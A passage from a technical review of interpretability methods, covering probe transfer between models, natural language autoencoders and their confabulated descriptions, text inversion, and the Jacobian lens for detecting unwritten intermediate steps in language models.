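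One control would be to run the first model and its probe on the same problem and use the probe's score to predict whether the second model will succeed. If that score predicts success as well as the transferred probe does, the second model's hidden states have added nothing to the prediction. The "unknown" label in Sadeghi and Becker's study partly avoids this problem because it depends on whether each model can itself answer a trivia question. These labels agreed only moderately between models, but transferred probes still kept 89 to 96% of the above-chance AUROC. However, most of the "unknown" cases were questions the model declined to answer, so the probe may largely be predicting whether the model will say "I don't know".

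### Intermediate values

Few of the labels in these transfer studies involve multi-step reasoning. Harmfulness and sentiment are judgments about a text, and most trivia questions test recall. Huang and colleagues' label describes steps in an argument, but another model assigned it by reading the text. Correctness on MATH is the only label that depends on a calculation with several steps, but it applies to the whole solution and doesn't indicate which value the model reached at any point.

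A brief search found no study that trains a probe for an intermediate value on one model and applies it to another. Merin looked for such values in several models but trained separate probes for each. In principle, a learned map between models could transfer a digit probe, because each of the probe's ten rows of weights can be converted with the same formula as a single direction. The logistic probes in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* have such rows, and in the best layers they predicted the correct results of written calculation steps with 80 to 90% accuracy.

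The signal's small size is a more serious obstacle. In one of Merin's models, information about an unwritten intermediate sum made up less than 1% of the variance left after he removed copies of the inputs. A map that explains 48 to 70% of the variance on neutral text could lose this information with almost no effect on its overall error. Anchors may have the same weakness, since they compare whole hidden states and a small change would barely affect any of the angles. Maps fitted only to the last token of each text may also fail at earlier positions, such as the closing bracket in "(2 + 3) × 4", where the 5 could be represented. Models from different families also split text differently, so positions may not match between them.

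Successful transfer would still need a control for copied digits, because the probe could be adding the 2 and the 3 itself in both models. Keeping only the last digit of each sum would prevent this. Problems that the second model gets wrong would be even more informative. For example, a model that answers "(2 + 3) × 4" with 24 may have computed 6 inside the brackets. If a probe trained on the first model regularly found 6 instead of 5 in such cases, it would be detecting the second model's own calculation, because neither the text nor the first model's result contains a 6.

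## Decoders that turn hidden states into text

A probe can find only what it was trained to find, so a probe for the value in brackets may detect a 5 but will miss everything else in the hidden state. An activation verbalizer avoids this limit by passing the hidden state (also called an activation) to a second language model, which describes it in ordinary sentences.

Patchscopes, which Liu and colleagues used to look for linking entities, turns hidden states into text without any training. Other methods train the second model. Activation oracles, for example, learn to answer questions about hidden states from examples where researchers already know the answer. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are trained without such answers.

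### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models and several open ones. An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the target, the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimizes the error of the round trip:

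loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average hidden state:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Training has two stages:

1. Cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one up to the cut. Train the verbalizer to write the summary from the last token's hidden state, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.
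2. Sample several descriptions of each hidden state and reward the verbalizer for those that lead to the best reconstructions. Train the reconstructor on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A linear probe that answers a yes-or-no question from a Qwen2.5-7B hidden state has 3,585 parameters, while the verbalizer for that model has about 7 billion. A linear probe can add two copied numbers, but the verbalizer can also multiply them and recall facts about them. If the hidden state contains copies of the symbols in "(2 + 3) × 4", the verbalizer can calculate the answer itself and write 20, even if the target model never did. Good reconstruction doesn't rule this out, because the reconstructor can rebuild most of the hidden state from the expression without using the 20.

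### The text-inversion objection

A verbalizer may only restate the text that the target has just read. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, call this text inversion and describe it as the usual objection to such methods. If the objection is right, a description can be correct about the notation and the topic but contain nothing about the computation. The exact inversion algorithms described earlier show that hidden states contain enough information to recover the text, and the first stage of NLA training teaches the verbalizer to summarize the preceding text.

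One example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is harder to explain this way. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit. But the verbalizer is a copy of the same model, so it could have predicted the rhyme from "carrot" and "grab it".

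They tested the description by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the hidden state at the line break:

Δ = reconstructor(edited description) − reconstructor(original description)

new h = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time. The reconstructor can therefore turn words into directions that affect the target's output. The result is weaker evidence that the original description was correct, since pushing the hidden state toward "mouse" might produce "mouse" whatever the state contained before. Making the same edit when the model isn't planning a rabbit rhyme would show how much the effect depends on the original plan.

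### Confabulated details

Descriptions often contain false details, which researchers call confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these usually fit the theme of the text. For example, a description might name a king from the right dynasty whom the text never mentions. Claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how common such errors are. A language model judge split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text that the target had read. It labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and had to quote the text for the first two labels. In a separate test, a judge saw only the description and answered questions about features of the text such as its topic, sentiment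 or tense. It also picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. The table gives the results for the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released.

| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description's tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
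| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The descriptions are informative even though most of their claims fail the check. In one case, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The description was right that the text was about a real name, and all three wrong names share the "ell" in "Grizzell".

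Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the check compares claims with the text, not with the target's computation. It can therefore mark an accurate description of the model's reasoning as wrong. For example, if the model wrongly computes 6 for the brackets in "(2 + 3) × 4", a description that reports the 6 contradicts the text. A correct guess about what the model will write next may also count as unsupported. The figures thus overstate how many claims misdescribe the hidden state, though invented names are errors by either standard.

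#### Why training doesn't remove them

Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs for three open models. As reconstruction improved during training, the descriptions gave more useful detail, but a larger share of their claims was unsupported or contradicted. To measure useful detail, they took pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and compared the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer when it saw the right description with the probability when it saw the other text's description. The typical ratio between the two was 1.8 to 3 after the summary stage and rose to between 3.3 and 11 within a few hundred updates.

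Both can increase because the reward is a reconstruction score, which, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, compares vectors and not claims. A false name that resembles the true one can bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original, so training can favor it over a vague but true statement. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related result by Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently. His decoder's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same hidden states better.

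The reward can also ignore true information. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description correctly calls it "horizontal". That leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0). For any guess u of length 1 with first coordinate u₁, the average squared error is:

½(2 − 2u₁) + ½(2 + 2u₁) = 2

Without the description, the error is also 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for ruling out half the possibilities.

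Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the hidden state along with the description. If the copy lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" identifies the right one, so including that word now earns a reward. They report that Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information on all three models while limiting the growth of confabulation and producing fewer writing defects. Flow-NLA still rewards descriptions for helping to predict the hidden state, not for agreeing with the text, so false details that help the prediction can still earn a reward.

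#### Turning text inversion into a method

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use text inversion deliberately. Their decoder, the inverter, tries to reconstruct the original text from the hidden state of its last token. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, then answers questions using only the reconstructed text, so a researcher can check whether an error arose in the inversion or in the answering.

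The inverter was first trained to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. It then wrote eight versions of each text and was trained to prefer the better ones. A version scored well if it preserved the gist, contained the answer to a question about a detail, and kept the right names and numbers. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B. UAV is the strongest earlier verbalizer in the comparison.

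| Method | Gist | Detail | Outputs that are mostly repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.018 | 0.036 | – |
| Activation oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 | – |
| UAV | 0.454 | 0.531 | – |
| Inverter, first stage only | 0.415 | 0.500 | 0.6% |
| Inverter, after four rounds of preference training | 0.593 | 0.624 | 28.4% |

With a different decoder, the gains over UAV were up to 17.1 points for gist and 9.3 points for detail. On clinical summaries, a kind of text not used in training, the inverter made up patients' names far less often than verbalizers trained on questions.

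The comparison is somewhat biased toward the inverter, because Qwen3-32B answered the questions for it, while the older verbalizers answered directly. This help can't fully explain the inverter's higher score, since the inverter had the same help after its first stage and still scored below UAV. But Qwen3-32B also supplied the gist and detail rewards during training and graded the final answers, so the inverter may have learned to produce text that Qwen3-32B rates highly. The inverter's outputs also grew from 27 to 49 words on average, and many became repetitive.

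Better inversion doesn't solve the original problem for multi-step reasoning. A perfect inverter would return "(2 + 3) × 4", and the answering model could then work out the 5 and the 20 itself.

### Different secret words behind the same text

Torrielli and colleagues answer the text-inversion objection with models that process identical text but have learned different secrets. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to give hints about a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever writing it. They then applied each original model's NLA, without retraining it, to that model's copies. This is reasonable because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs lose little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of their targets.

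The prompts asked for the secret but contained none of the three words. At positions where all three copies had the same text, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12 to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. A verbalizer that recovered only the text would have produced the same descriptions for all three copies.

This is good evidence that NLAs can find information that isn't in the text. However, the secret word was stored in the model's weights during fine-tuning, so the model recalled it rather than computing it from the prompt. The word also influences nearly everything the model is about to write, whereas an intermediate value in a calculation may be present at only a few positions and matter for only one later step. To test whether NLAs can find such values, one could fine-tune copies of a model to treat an operator differently, so that "2 ∘ 3" means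 5 in one copy and 6 in another. Any difference between the NLA's descriptions of the same expression would have to come from the target model's own calculation.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for unwritten steps with a much simpler decoder. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens, a correction to the logit lens. Before applying the unembedding matrix W_U, it multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix J that estimates the effect of the later layers, which the logit lens ignores:

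J = average of ∂(final hidden state at this or a later token) / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

The average covers many token positions in 1,000 ordinary texts. The lens produces a ranked list of tokens that the hidden state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Because J is a fixed matrix that nobody trained to predict intermediate values, the lens can't solve the problem itself, whereas an NLA can. However, the lens can name only single tokens.

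The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed about 8% further through, and 49 came first only in the final layers. Yu had found hardly any trace of such intermediate results at the last token, but had studied longer problems and a different model.

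#### Swapping an unwritten step

Gurnee and colleagues call each token's direction in the hidden state its lens vector. To test whether the model uses "spider", they measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the hidden state contained, swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced the answer matching the new token in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

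The "spider" vector might contain some of the answer "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answer vectors. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as expected if the model finds the animal first and then the number of legs.

They also built a probe direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, from the average hidden states of prompts that imply that concept. They split each direction into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The combination explained about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance. They then repeated the swaps on 90 questions.

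| What they swapped | New answer matched the swap |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| The part of the probe direction made of lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe direction | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens vectors held at their original values | 6% |

Most of what the probe reads therefore has little direct effect on the answer. This contrast arises partly because the lens is built to pick out directions that affect later layers.

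A concept that the lens detects may go unused in some tasks. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or just continue the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the first two answers, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens vectors to a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a small store of information available to many brain processes. They suggest that models need this workspace for flexible reasoning and reporting but not for routine processing.

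The effects of removing the ten most active lens vectors at each position fit this account. The strongest form of this intervention reduced accuracy on multi-step questions almost to zero but barely affected many multiple-choice and classification tasks. On GSM8K, the model did much better if it could write out its steps, which gives it another place to store intermediate values.

The intervention evidence is weakest for numbers. In a test that swapped countries, months, animals and number words across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and the number-word swaps did poorly. The model may handle small integers outside the workspace, or its representation of them may not match the lens vectors for the number tokens. Activation patching supported the order of steps in the "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" example, but the swap results give little reason to expect that replacing the intermediate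 5 with a 6 in "(2 + 3) × 4" would work as reliably as replacing a spider with an ant.

### Scores on known intermediate values

Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses against known intermediate steps, using six sets of prompts that included two-step factual questions, arithmetic with several operations, rhymes and translation. Each prompt required a single-token concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. They chose one position per prompt and counted how often the concept was among the top k tokens in any layer.

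The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step questions but substantial for arithmetic. The tuned lens did worst because it is trained to predict the model's output, which makes it skip ahead to the answer. On one question it showed the answer, "red", from 38% of the way through the layers, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

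As with Liu and colleagues' Patchscopes results, some matches may be accidental because every layer was searched. A correct solution also needs the known value, but the model might have reached its answer another way. The swaps help with this second problem because they test whether the concept affects the answer.

None of the NLA studies discussed here includes a comparable score. Lek and colleagues tested properties of the text, its continuation and the model's behavior, and Torrielli and colleagues tested secret words. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for knowledge that a model doesn't state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Torrielli and colleagues also mention a test that read only the last position before the answer to look for unspoken reasoning on math problems. But ordinary math problems can often be solved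 in several ways, so they don't have a fixed list of intermediate values to check against.

The way NLAs learn gives some reason to expect low scores. In Gurnee and colleagues' models, the lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states, although they carried most of the effect of the intermediate steps. An NLA with an FVE of 0.75 leaves 25% of the variance unexplained, so it could miss the part that the lens vectors account for and still reconstruct the rest well.
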